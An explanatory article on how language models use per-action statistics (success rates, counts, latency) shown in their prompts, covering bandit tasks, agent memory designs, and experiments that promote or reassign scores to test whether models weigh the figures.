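# How language models respond to per-action statistics in the prompt

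## What per-action statistics are and why their effect is disputed

Per-action statistics are figures in a language model's prompt that describe the past or expected results of each action available to the model, such as how often the action succeeded, how many times the system has used it, and how long it took. Developers include them to help the model choose better, but whether the figures cause better choices is disputed. A model can shift towards the option with the better figures without weighing them. It can also ignore the figures for good or bad reasons.

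### Models and actions

A large language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text and writes by sampling from them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, it only continues the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A model at this stage might extend the pattern by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy. After instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, the model answers that the capital is Paris. Leading models then go through many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well with human raters or that a program can verify. This later training builds on the first round without erasing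 it, so the tendency to extend patterns is still a possible explanation for what a tuned model does with a table of numbers.

A language model only produces text, so other code must turn that text into an action. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the model's output suggests a tool call, and the developer's code carries it out and sends back the result. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, describe the process more generally as a model turning one text into another and a parsing function turning the second text into a concrete action. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, required models to answer in a structured format whose "first tool" field could hold only one of two tool names. An action is therefore an option that the model can choose at a given step and that the surrounding code can carry out.

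### An example

Take an assistant that answers factual questions. For each question it can answer directly, retrieve a document first, or ask the user to clarify, and its prompt contains this record:

| Action | Uses | Success rate | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 200 | 62% | 1.2 s |
| Retrieve | 180 | 78% | 3.9 s |
| Ask a clarifying question | 20 | 85% | 9 s |

Latency is the time from the request to the finished response, including any tool calls. The *statistics block* is the part of the prompt that holds the figures. Here it is a table, but a list or a sentence for each action would also work.

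In these invented figures, the action with the highest success rate is also the slowest and by far the least used. It succeeded in 17 of 20 uses (85%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%. The interval for Retrieve, about 71% to 83%, lies entirely within that range.

So the table does not settle which action is best, even for someone who cares only about correct answers. A greedy chooser picks the clarifying question because it has the highest average so far, however few trials that average rests on. A more cautious chooser might start from a guess of 60% for every action and give that guess the weight of 20 trials. The estimate for the clarifying question then drops to (17 + 12) / 40, or 72.5%. Retrieve, with about 140 successes, comes to (140 + 12) / 200, or 76%, so the cautious chooser picks Retrieve. Accounting for time can change the choice again. If each second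 of waiting subtracts ten percentage points from an action's success rate, Answer directly scores 62 − 12 = 50 and Retrieve scores 78 − 39 = 39.

### How prompts come to carry such figures

Agent memory is one way that per-action statistics get into a prompt. An agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, and its memory is a store of notes from earlier tasks that the system inserts into later prompts. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built LLMA-Mem, a memory framework for teams of agents. LLMA-Mem extracts strategies from past tasks and puts them before the current task in the prompt, each with a title, a success rate in brackets and a description of what to do. The success rate is *s* / (*s* + *f*), where *s* and *f* are the numbers of times the strategy succeeded and failed.

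One record in LLMA-Mem's store, a workflow for writing software jointly, has 24 successes and 22 failures. The template prints the success rate, about 0.52, but not the counts, so this strategy looks almost the same in the prompt as one that worked once in two attempts. On coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.60 on a score that combines the quality of the result with the quality of the agents' communication, and a language model did the grading. LLMA-Mem also ranks stored strategies by their relevance to the task plus their success rate, after standardising both, and by default passes only the top three items to the model. A change in a strategy's rate can therefore alter what the agents do by changing which strategies they are shown, apart from any effect of reading the number.

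Other memory designs attach different numbers to each memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives each entry two counters, which record how often it was helpful and how often it was harmful. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the top three memories, each with a learned utility, a single number for how useful the memory is.

Bandit tasks come from an older line of work and are named after a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a predefined set of actions, receives random feedback, and must balance exploring uncertain actions against exploiting those that seem to give high rewards. The agent doesn't know the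 average rewards and learns only from the results of its own choices. In the text version of *DORA Explorer* (2026), the actions are five coloured buttons. The prompt lists how often the model has pressed each button and the average reward from it, and the model must name the next button to press. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) used an earlier prompt design that gave the history either as a raw list of rounds or as a summary of plays and average rewards. Only the summary counts as a statistics block here, because with the raw list the model has to work out the averages itself. The figures in a bandit task also depend on the model's earlier choices. If an action does badly on its first trial, the model may never try it again, and the poor average then stays in the prompt.

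Work on cost-aware agents uses forecasts where the other lines use tallies. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study a setting close to the example, in which a model either answers a question or first retrieves a passage. The model works with two probabilities of success, one for answering at once and one for answering after retrieval. The first comes from the model's own stated confidence, which a regression corrects against validation data. The second is an average for the retriever and the model together, and it does not vary from question to question. Each correct answer earns 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ if the model retrieved first, so retrieval pays when

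*p*(retrieve) × γ ≥ *p*(direct).

With the rates from the example table, and leaving aside the clarifying question, the condition is 0.78γ ≥ 0.62, or γ of at least about 0.795. Retrieval is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the value of a correct answer by no more than about a fifth.

In research on tool choice, the statistics look most like an operations log. Nakayashiki's prompts gave the record of the last 180 to 365 runs for each of two interchangeable tools, one with a success rate between 80% and 93% and the other between 50% and 70%. The two tools did not differ in speed or price. In ordinary use, actions differ a good deal in these respects. For an agent that browses the web, *MyAG* (2026) reports an average of 1.00 second for a scroll, 3.66 seconds for a click and 7.82 seconds for a wait. A developer who keeps such measurements can include latency among the statistics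 in the prompt.

### Policy, choice share and promotion

In reinforcement learning a *policy* is the rule that takes an agent from its situation to an action. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F has a very simple one. A language model's policy is usually a matter of probabilities, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. Write it as

π(*a* | *x*, *S*),

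the probability of action *a* given the task *x* and the statistics block *S*. The task here includes the instructions and any stated objective. Ding and colleagues write their agent in much the same way, as a distribution over the next action given the query, the available actions, their costs and the observations so far, with the supplied estimates as one more condition. Since the model emits text, π(*a* | *x*, *S*) is the total probability of all the responses that the parser reads as *a*.

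To estimate this probability, researchers usually run the prompt many times and compute the action's *choice share*, the fraction of trials in which the model picks it. If the assistant retrieves in 60 trials out of 100, the choice share of Retrieve is 0.60. When the trials cover different questions, the choice share estimates the average of π across those questions.

*Promotion* means raising one action's displayed statistics while everything else in the prompt stays the same. Let *S*⁺ be the example table with 92% in place of 78% in the row for Retrieve. The effect of the promotion on Retrieve is

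Δ = π(Retrieve | *x*, *S*⁺) − π(Retrieve | *x*, *S*).

As long as every response parses as one of the three actions, their probabilities sum to one, so any increase for Retrieve lowers the combined probability of the other two. Promotion changes only the display and does not make retrieval work better, so a positive Δ is evidence about the model's choices but not evidence that its answers have improved.

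### Three explanations

Suppose an experimenter promotes Retrieve and its choice share rises, or fails to rise. At least three accounts can explain either result.

Under *optimisation*, the model chooses the best action given the displayed figures and the stated objective. A promotion should then shift the choice when it changes which action is best, and not otherwise. For example, if only correctness counts, raising Answer directly from 62% to 70% should not shift the choice, because Retrieve still has a higher figure.

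In template-following, the model chooses an action because the prompt's wording, ordering or repetition marks it as favoured, without weighing the figures. If the developer's software sorts the table by success rate, raising an action's rate may move it to the top row, and the model may choose it more often only because of its position. If the table's order is fixed, raising the rate may have no effect.

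Under the *prior-preference* explanation, the model tends to choose a certain action before it sees any statistics, and the figures do little to change that. A high choice share for Retrieve may then have been just as high without the statistics, and a flat share may mean the model would have answered directly whatever the block contained.

Each of the three explanations has some support. Ding and colleagues' method relies on optimisation, since it assumes that a model given explicit probabilities can reason its way to the best action. Min and colleagues (2022), whom Austin and colleagues cite, argue that models do not really learn from the examples in a prompt and only adapt what they already know to the format of those examples, which supports template-following. This effect is easy to miss. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), on tuning controllers with a language model, first credited the model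 with inferring a structure that the format example in the prompt already contained. In support of prior preference, Ding and colleagues point out that many agents follow a fixed routine. They describe ChatGPT's Deep Research as always asking one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and the coding agent SWE-agent as starting by reading through the existing code.

An action's name can also give a model a prior preference. Austin and colleagues use the term *semantic priors* for the associations between words and expected reward that a model learns in pretraining. They count any influence of an action's name as a departure from reward-driven choice, because only past actions and rewards bear on the best choice in a classical bandit task.

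That standard is right for buttons with arbitrary labels, but it is too strict for the assistant. The name "Retrieve" implies that a document will arrive, and a question about an obscure date needs one more than a question about the capital of France does. Austin and colleagues allow that such associations can help when they match the task. Sample size also matters. The cautious chooser who discounted 17 successes in 20 was sensibly relying on a prior guess. If the displayed rate for the clarifying question rose from 85% to 90% on the same 20 uses, that chooser's estimate would rise from 72.5% to 75%, still below Retrieve's 76%, so the choice would not change. An observer who saw only the flat choice share might well attribute it to stubbornness. More than one account can also apply to the same model, which might follow the figures when the gaps are wide and rely on habit when they are narrow.

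### Why the difference matters

The three accounts can predict the same choices for a long time and then predict different ones, which matters to anyone who relies on the model to choose well. Suppose three assistants each retrieve in 70% of cases, one because it bases its choice on the figures, one because it favours Retrieve's position in the table, and one out of habit. Then the document index goes stale and Retrieve's true success rate falls to 40%, which the log records correctly. The first assistant switches to another action. The other two keep retrieving despite the evidence in their prompts, and the operator could not have predicted this difference from the earlier choice shares.

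An assistant that weighs the figures depends on the accuracy of its log. A run of luck over 20 uses, a generous definition of success or deliberate falsification will mislead it more reliably than they would mislead an assistant that ignores the table. The account also matters for steerability, meaning how far, how accurately and with what side effects a model's input can change its behaviour. A developer who edits success rates to redirect a model needs the model to respond to the rates themselves.

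The right fix also depends on what drives the model's choice. If the model optimises, the developer should improve the data by running more trials of rare actions, reporting accurate counts and stating clearly how much a second is worth. If the model follows the template, cleaner data will not help until the layout stops favouring one row. If the model acts out of habit, the developer may have to change the instructions, train the model further, or have ordinary code apply the rule instead.

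## Deciding which statistics to show and how to write them

A developer has to decide which statistics to include in the prompt before testing whether a model weighs them. This decision determines what even an ideal chooser could learn from the statistics block. If the block omits information relevant to choosing an action, a model that ignores the rest may be acting sensibly, and readers couldn't tell from the results whether it was.

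### Raw history or summary

A developer with a log of past results can paste the log into the prompt, one line per use, or give summary statistics for each action. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024), a study of bandit tasks written in ordinary language, calls these raw history and summarised history. The raw history gets longer every round. The summary contains the current round and each action's average reward and number of uses, so its length stays about the same.

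In a simple bandit task the summary loses nothing that an ideal chooser needs. Suppose an action succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability *p*, independently each time. If the log contains *s* successes and *f* failures for it, the probability of those results is

pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

This expression does not depend on the order of the results, so two logs with the same *s* and *f* for every action support any given guess about the success rates equally well. This holds even though the model chose which actions to try, because those choices depended only on results already in the log and add no factor that involves *p*.

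Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once you have it, the rest of the log adds no information about the unknown rates. Here, each button's count and reward sum are sufficient. The count and average reward work just as well, since multiplying them gives the sum. Summarizing five buttons therefore takes ten numbers, however long the log is.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, give a formal version. A posterior sampler behaves as if it had updated its beliefs about the rewards by Bayes' rule, drawn one possibility from those beliefs and acted on it. They prove that, if rewards follow one of a broad family of standard distributions and do not depend on earlier rounds, a posterior sampler must satisfy

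π(*a* | *D*) = π(*a* | *D*′)

for every action *a* whenever the histories *D* and *D*′ have the same sufficient statistic. Reordering the log, for instance, must leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of a history affects a model's choices. They used transformers trained specifically for bandit tasks, so the results do not directly describe a general language model reading a prompt. In tasks with success-or-failure rewards, they sorted each history by reward and compared the choice probabilities before and after. The probabilities shifted systematically at every history length from 50 to 500 rounds. Each test used 5,000 environments, enough to detect a very small shift, so statistical significance does not show that order matters much. One of the transformers failed these tests even though, in one type of task, its rewards came close to those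 of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that samples from the posterior. A model may therefore still choose well even if it falls short of ideal reasoning by responding differently to a log and to its summary.

The summary is no longer sufficient when an action's success depends on the case. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, point out that 2*K* numbers are enough to summarize *K* arms, but a contextual bandit, where the reward also depends on features of the current case, may have no such short summary. The same applies to the question-answering assistant, whose 78% for Retrieve could combine 95% on obscure dates with 50% on arithmetic. The single figure would then be too low for obscure dates and too high for arithmetic. Separate rows for each type of question would help, but each row would cover fewer trials.

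### What language models do with each form

The experiments in *Can large language models explore in-context?* compared the two forms on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the main task one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 presses. Five two-way choices gave 32 prompt designs:

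- buttons to press, or advertisements to show
- neutral wording, or a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation
- raw history, or a summary
- a single choice as the answer, or a probability for each option
- an immediate answer, or step-by-step reasoning first

Rewards over 100 rounds are too noisy to separate good choosers from bad ones, so *Can large language models explore in-context?* relied on *suffix failures*. A suffix failure here is a run in which the model never picks the best button in the second half of the run. The table shows four of the GPT-4 results, each from ten runs, and the results of two standard algorithms for comparison.

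| Chooser | History and prompting | Suffix failures | Rounds with the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Raw, no additions | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | Summary, no additions | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Summary, hint, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | The same, with a final reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy algorithm | | 48% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | | 1% | 62% |

Only the configuration with the final reminder explored well. Every other combination of model and prompt either had suffix failures or kept pressing all the buttons almost equally often.

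With only the summary added, GPT-4 failed about as often as before, but in a different way. It now picked the button with the highest average in nearly every round. It still pressed its least-used button once or twice per run on average, so it usually had several averages to compare. GPT-4 seems to act on the averages without allowing for how few presses they are based on.

A longer test compared the summary with the raw history, keeping the rest of the successful configuration the same, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each. Suffix failures occurred in about 1 of 40 runs with the summary and 5 of 40 with the raw history, a difference that could be due to chance. The median reward was higher with the raw history (0.65 against 0.54), on a scale where a weaker button averages 0 and the best one averages 1. These data show that the summary was part of the only prompt that worked, which is a narrower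 finding than the paper's claim that external summarisation is essential for good behaviour.

A model can fail a bandit task because it explores too little or because it cannot work out the averages. Harris and Slivkins tested averaging without exploration, using what they call exploitation puzzles. They generated a history with the same number of results for each of five arms, gave it to the model in raw form, and asked which arm had the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the history grew longer and as the gap between the top two averages narrowed, which partly explains their earlier trouble with raw logs. GPT-5-mini answered every puzzle correctly, so an inability to average a list of results is a poor explanation when a newer model chooses badly among a few actions.

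Contextual puzzles remained harder. In one that described a room in words and offered actions such as eating the food, linear regression picked the best action about 70% of the time, and every language model configuration, including those using GPT-5.2, did worse. The method of summarising also mattered. On a numerical puzzle with five arms and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o did little better than guessing when the prompt contained averages over clusters of similar cases. It reached about 50% when the prompt kept only the past cases most like the current one, and about 60% when it kept only the most similar clusters. A developer who chooses how to compress a log of varied cases is therefore making part of the decision for the model.

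### Averages, counts and several metrics

Even in the simple case, an average is not enough without a count, because a cautious chooser needs the count to give less weight to small samples. Printing "17 of 20 (85%)" gives both and takes a few tokens. Nie and colleagues also gave the model a precomputed exploration bonus for each action, which shrinks as the action's count grows.

Models may not give a printed count its proper weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read about a coin, either as a sequence of tosses or as totals of heads and tails. The researchers then added new tosses, 16 by default, and measured how far the model's estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64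 new ones in either form. For the nine models, the 64 old tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when shown as a sequence, and between 9 and 151 when shown as totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave totals the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether the totals added up to 8 or 64. They apparently responded more to the presence of a count than to its size. When a model first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, it gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in both forms, though its answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. The task was to estimate a coin's bias, and the results may differ when a model chooses between actions. Still, the findings are a reason to let the model reason before it answers, and not to assume that it has taken the "Uses" column into account just because the column is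 there.

Adding a second metric can leave a test without a right answer. When the prompt shows only success rates, anyone can work out which action the figures favour once they decide how far to trust small samples. In the example table, each action that succeeds more often is also slower, so any of the three choices is defensible once latency is included. A tester who wants a right answer should either show one metric or state in the prompt how much increase in success rate justifies each extra second of latency.

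The form of the objective also determines which latency figure to print. If every additional second of delay is equally bad, the average is enough. If the user leaves after five seconds, the share of responses that finish within five seconds would be the better statistic. An action that takes 3.9 seconds every time always meets that deadline, while one that takes 2 seconds on most questions and 12 on the rest has a similar average but often misses it.

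### Names and order

Austin and colleagues measured how much an action's name, as opposed to its results, can influence a model's choices. They gave the arms of a bandit task helpful or misleading names and calculated each model's *regret*, the reward it lost compared with always choosing the best arm, on a normalised scale. After nine turns with three arms, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, with regrets of 0.13 and 0.27, and it usually tried all three arms. OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 1.00 in a clothing task with misleading names. It never tried a second arm, so the prompt could not contain evidence that another arm was better.

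Arbitrary labels remove most of this influence. Nie and colleagues built two versions of their tasks, one with names such as "Video AA" and one with invented products such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". For the assistant, calling the actions A, B and C would isolate the effect of the figures, but it would also remove the useful information in their names. A test with arbitrary labels shows whether the model can use the numbers, but people will rely on the model with the real names in place, so it makes sense to test both versions.

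If the rows stay in a fixed order, a change in an action's rate doesn't also move its row, but the same action is always at the top. Three actions have only six possible orders, so a test can use each order equally often. The prompt may also list the actions outside the block. The bandit prompt in *DORA Explorer* lists the five colours in four places, including the instructions on how to answer, and always starts with blue. Shuffling only the block would leave the other three lists in their original order.

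### A well-formed block and common faults

In other respects that prompt is a good model. Each button has its own line, in identical wording. A button that the model has not pressed has a count of 0 and no average, which avoids the mistake of printing 0% for an action that has never had the chance to fail. The prompt also states the goal, the number of rounds and the exact form of the answer. Adapted to the assistant, with the figures from the example table, such a block might read:

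```
Results for 400 questions, 1-30 November 2026
Correct: answers that passed the check (higher is better)
Latency: average seconds from request to finished response (lower is better)

Answer directly: used 200 times, 124 correct (62%), latency 1.2 s
Retrieve: used 180 times, 140 correct (78%), latency 3.9 s
Ask a clarifying question: used 20 times, 17 correct (85%), latency 9.0 s

Goal: the highest percentage correct, minus 10 points per second of latency
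```

A model can still choose badly when the block of statistics is clear. *DORA Explorer* used its own format to run Llama-3.1 8B on the task with one 60% button and four 40% buttons, 20 times for 500 rounds each. At temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token, 90% of the runs were suffix failures. The greedy algorithm, which tries each button once and then follows the averages, failed in 46.5% of its runs.

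The model chose the best button in exactly 10% of rounds overall, and 18 of the 20 runs were suffix failures. The most likely explanation is that it pressed a single button throughout each run, and that this button was the best one in two of them. If so, the block never contained two averages to compare, and we can't tell from this experiment how the model would have compared them. DORA's own method had no suffix failures, but that improvement came from a different way of selecting actions, in which the method generates several candidates and samples among them according to a score. To find out whether a model uses the statistics, it is better to fill in every row beforehand, as Harris and Slivkins did with their histories, than to let the model generate its own record.

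Missing counts are the most damaging of three faults in the block that can also spoil a test, because without counts the experimenter can't tell which response is right. A rise from 85% to 90% could mean one more success in 20 uses, which would not have changed the cautious chooser's decision, or 100 more in 2,000, which is far stronger evidence.

Some metrics don't make clear whether higher or lower is better. A high success rate is clearly good and a long latency clearly bad, but a column headed "score", "cost index" or "rating" may run either way. If the model mistakes a penalty for a reward, raising the figure will push its choices the wrong way. It will then seem to ignore the statistic or prefer worse outcomes, when it has only misread the label. Adding a few words such as "lower is better" prevents this.

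Stale figures are harder to spot because the block looks normal. Suppose the document index breaks after Retrieve's first 180 uses, and only 8 of the next 20 succeed. The running total is then 148 out of 200, or 74%, although the action now works 40% of the time. Because the success rate has changed, the count and the total are no longer sufficient. An ideal chooser could ignore the order of the results before, but now the order gives the most important information. Printing the dates the figures cover, or restricting the figures to recent uses, makes such a change visible.

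Models may do little to correct for stale figures. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three models plan routes through nine rooms whose connections were hidden. Some prompts included statistics on the layout, for example that one room lay to the west of another 83% of the time. When the models wrote formal descriptions of the map for a planning program, they often included connections that the statistics suggested but that they had not observed, and they did so more often when the percentage was higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. All the percentages were accurate, and using them cut model calls by about 40% compared with planning only from observations. The experiment did not test outdated percentages, so the harm from them is an inference.

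## Promoting one option and measuring the change in choices

Once every row has figures and the prompt states a goal, a tester can promote one action and count how often the model picks it before and after. The harder parts are choosing edits that should change a good decision-maker's choice and running enough trials to distinguish a real shift from the model's ordinary variation.

### The experiment step by step

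For the question-answering assistant, with the statistics block and goal from the previous section, the experiment could go like this:

1. Save the complete prompt for each of 200 questions, including the instructions and any notes from memory.
2. Give each question a random row order, and keep that order for the question in every later run.
3. Run all 200 prompts with the true figures. The resulting choice shares are the baseline.
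4. Promote Retrieve by raising its displayed success rate, and run the same prompts again.
5. Demote Retrieve by lowering the rate below its true value.
6. Promote and demote the other actions in turn.
7. Repeat the promotions at several sizes.
8. Run the baseline a second time, to see how much the choices vary when nothing has changed.

The counts have to change along with the percentages. If the block shows 96% for Retrieve, it should also show 173 correct out of 180. If it still shows 140 correct, the count contradicts the percentage, and the model has good reason to disregard the line. When an agent acts over several steps, the tester should restart from a saved point and regenerate only the next choice, because a different choice changes the history for all later steps.

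This table gives each action's score under the block's goal (percentage correct minus 10 points per second of latency) after various edits to the displayed success rates:

| Edit | Answer directly | Retrieve | Ask a clarifying question | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 39 | −5 | Answer directly |
| Retrieve raised to 84% | 50 | 45 | −5 | Answer directly |
| Retrieve raised to 96% | 50 | 57 | −5 | Retrieve |
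| Retrieve lowered to 60% | 50 | 21 | −5 | Answer directly |
| Answer directly raised to 76% | 64 | 39 | −5 | Answer directly |
| Answer directly lowered to 40% | 28 | 39 | −5 | Retrieve |
| Clarifying question raised to 95% | 50 | 39 | 5 | Answer directly |

Only two of the edits change which action is best, so a model that optimises should change its choices under those two and not under the others. If Retrieve's share already rises at 84%, the model may be reacting to the larger number itself. It may also be choosing with some randomness, so that any improvement in an action's score makes the model slightly more likely to choose it. Testing several sizes of edit helps because a model that works out the totals should show a sudden jump near 89%, where Retrieve overtakes the Answer directly action.

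Promoting the clarifying question is a useful check because the question takes nine seconds and cannot be the best option even with a success rate of 100%. Editing the other rows also guards against a false conclusion about Retrieve, because if Retrieve's share of choices rises whichever row the tester promotes, its own success rate is not the cause.

A promotion should also be large enough that a cautious chooser would pick the promoted option. At 92%, Retrieve scores 53 and Answer directly scores 50 on the displayed figures, but the two are tied on the cautious chooser's estimates. At 96%, Retrieve scores higher on both.

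Promoting an option also has little measurable effect if models already choose it almost every time. In Nakayashiki's experiment with two interchangeable tools, the prompt also included one note from memory. When the note was irrelevant, the 11 models named the worse tool in only 0.4% of runs, even though the prompt reported that the better tool had just failed. Promoting the better tool could hardly have raised its share, so a tester would have to demote it instead. The experiment also gives a reason to keep the notes fixed. With the same log of past results, the worse tool's share rose to 11.6% when the note was a lesson that the model itself had written about the better tool's chance failure.

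### How precise the measurement is

Suppose the model retrieves on 80 of the 200 questions at baseline and on 120 of them after the promotion to 96%, a rise from 40% to 60%. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, either way, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points. That is enough to show that the promotion had an effect, but not whether the effect is modest or large. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 740 trials per condition.

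The calculation ignores the fact that both conditions used the same questions. Say that 50 questions switched to Retrieve and 10 switched away from it. The net change is still 40 questions out of 200, but the standard error is now

√(60 − 40² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.036,

and the interval shrinks to about 7 points either side. Replaying the same tasks also reveals how much of the behaviour stayed put: of the 120 questions on which the model had not retrieved, 70 did not move.

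Asking 20 questions ten times each also yields 200 trials, but they contain much less information. If repeats of the same question correlate at 0.5, the 200 trials contain about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent trials. For a fixed number of trials, it is therefore better to ask more questions than to repeat each one more often.

A few repeats are still necessary to measure how much the answers to identical prompts vary. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the model twice in each condition. It takes the rate at which calls from different conditions disagree and subtracts the average rate at which repeat calls within a condition disagree. If the two rates are 30% and 10%, the edit accounts for 20 percentage points of the disagreement.

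Testing six edits also means making six comparisons with the baseline. If none of the edits had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. The tester should decide beforehand which comparison matters most.

### Score reassignment and the notation control

No published experiment appears to promote one action's statistics and then measure choice, quality and latency together. The closest experiments use *score reassignment*, which keeps the same scores in the prompt but changes which action each belongs to. For the assistant, this could mean swapping the results of Answer directly and Retrieve, so that Answer directly shows 78% and Retrieve 62%. A promotion puts a new and unusually high number in the prompt, and the model might react to that alone. A swap avoids this problem because it adds no new numbers.

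Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, used score reassignment in an optimisation task run by an LLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model had to adapt a neural network that predicts how the solutions of a physical equation develop over time. The network had learned one version of the equation, such as slow transport, and had to be adapted to another, such as fast transport. In each of 20 trials, the model chose a *configuration*, a set of 12 fine-tuning settings including the learning rate and training schedule. The experimenters' code then trained a fresh copy of the network with those settings and reported its error on validation data. The model saw its earlier configurations and their scores, a description of the equation, and diagnostics from training.

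With so many possible configurations, a choice share would be of little use, since the model may never propose exactly the same one twice. Chan and Mora Jimenez measured the distance between two configurations *a* and *a*′ instead:

d(*a*, *a*′) = (1/12) × (Σ |*āⱼ* − *ā′ⱼ*| + *m*).

The sum is over the eight numeric settings, each rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of the four categorical settings on which the configurations differ. Each categorical difference therefore adds 1/12, or about 0.083, to the distance. If two configurations differ only in their schedule and by a quarter of the range on one numeric setting, their distance is 1.25/12, or about 0.104.

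The replay covered 18 searches, or *traces*, from six adaptation tasks with three random seeds each. In each trace, Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to an early, a middle and a late decision. At each one, they rebuilt the original prompt, shuffled the scores among the configurations already tried, and had the model propose the next configuration again, five times per condition. They did not continue the search from the new proposals.

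The comparison was a *notation control*, a rewrite that changes how the numbers look but not their values. For instance, it turned 0.0129 into 1.29e-2 and kept every score with its own configuration. For the assistant, an equivalent control would write 0.78 in place of 78% in every row. If a model changes its choice after such a rewrite, some of its response to other edits may also come from how the prompt looks.

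Chan and Mora Jimenez measured how far each new proposal was from the one in the log, then subtracted the distance under the notation control from the distance under reassignment. The median effect was +0.085, about one categorical setting, with a 95% interval from +0.073 to +0.108. The effect was positive in all 18 traces. The notation control had a median effect of zero compared with rerunning an identical prompt.

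The significance test is deliberately strict. Decisions from one search are not independent, and searches on the same task may not be either, so the test treats each of the six tasks as a single observation. If reassignment did nothing, each task's effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability of six positive effects would be 1/2⁶, or 0.0156. This is the reported *p*-value and the lowest the test can give with six tasks.

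Other comparisons make it unlikely that the model was only reacting to the prompt being altered. The notation rewrite changed more characters than the reassignment did (76 to 160, against 22 to 95). The effect also persisted when Chan and Mora Jimenez moved each trial's training diagnostics together with its score, so a mismatch between the two can't explain it. Reassignment affected some settings much more than others. The number of prediction steps used in training differed from the logged proposal in 49.6% of cases after reassignment, against 14.4% when the model was given the identical prompt again. For the choice of optimiser, the rates were nearly the same, at 7.8% and 6.3%.

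The same model responded to scores even though it started with a strong preference, which Chan and Mora Jimenez measured before it had seen any scores. The median learning rate in its first proposal was 0.0005 when they showed it a description of one equation and 0.001 when they showed it a description of the other, whichever equation the network actually had to handle. The median first proposal had a lower error than 91.7% of randomly chosen configurations for the same task.

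Chan and Mora Jimenez write that the intervention "does not show that this response is rational or improves held-out ...". It also does not show that using the scores explains why the model beat random search in all 36 of their matched comparisons. They tested one model on two fairly simple equations. The distance they measured shows that the next proposal moved, but not whether it moved towards the configuration that now had the best score. With a short menu of actions, a tester can check this directly.

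### Reassignment with four actions

Xu and colleagues ran this check on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in research on agent memory. The model chose among four ways of selecting training data for a classifier. Its prompt held 24 records, each giving an earlier choice and a score for how well it had turned out. In one condition, they shuffled the scores among the actions. In another, they reordered the records, keeping each action with its score.

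Shuffling the scores changed 80.7% of the decisions, after the correction for repeat calls, while moving whole records changed none. Both results were the same when meaningless labels replaced the actions' names, so these choices cannot have depended on position or name.

GPT-6 Astra picked the action with the highest average score every time, before and after the shuffle. Where its choice stayed the same, the shuffle must have left the same action with the highest average, so these cases don't show that the model ignored the changed scores. Xu and colleagues had built the histories so that simple rules would pick different actions. Picking the action with the single best result matched only 45% of the model's choices, and picking the most frequent action matched only 18%. The result is strong evidence that the model used the scores, but no evidence that it allowed for small samples, because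 a rule that always picks the highest average would make the same choices.

The choices of older and smaller models depended less clearly on the scores. Shuffling the scores changed between 11.5% and 32.5% of decisions for three versions of GPT-5.6, while moving whole records changed less than 2%. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, shuffling the scores changed 24.6% of decisions and moving whole records changed 15.4%, which suggests that position had a considerable effect on its choices. The experimental set-ups differed, so the models' percentages are not directly comparable.

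Xu and colleagues also measured how false scores affect the quality of the outcome. In one test, GPT-6 Astra started from eight completed trials of a machine-learning task, ran three more experiments and then submitted a final configuration. With the true scores, its submissions averaged 0.618 on held-out data. With the scores shuffled among the eight trials, the average fell to 0.359, although the three new experiments returned accurate results. Random search fell less, from 0.610 to 0.443, so it outperformed the model when the scores were shuffled.

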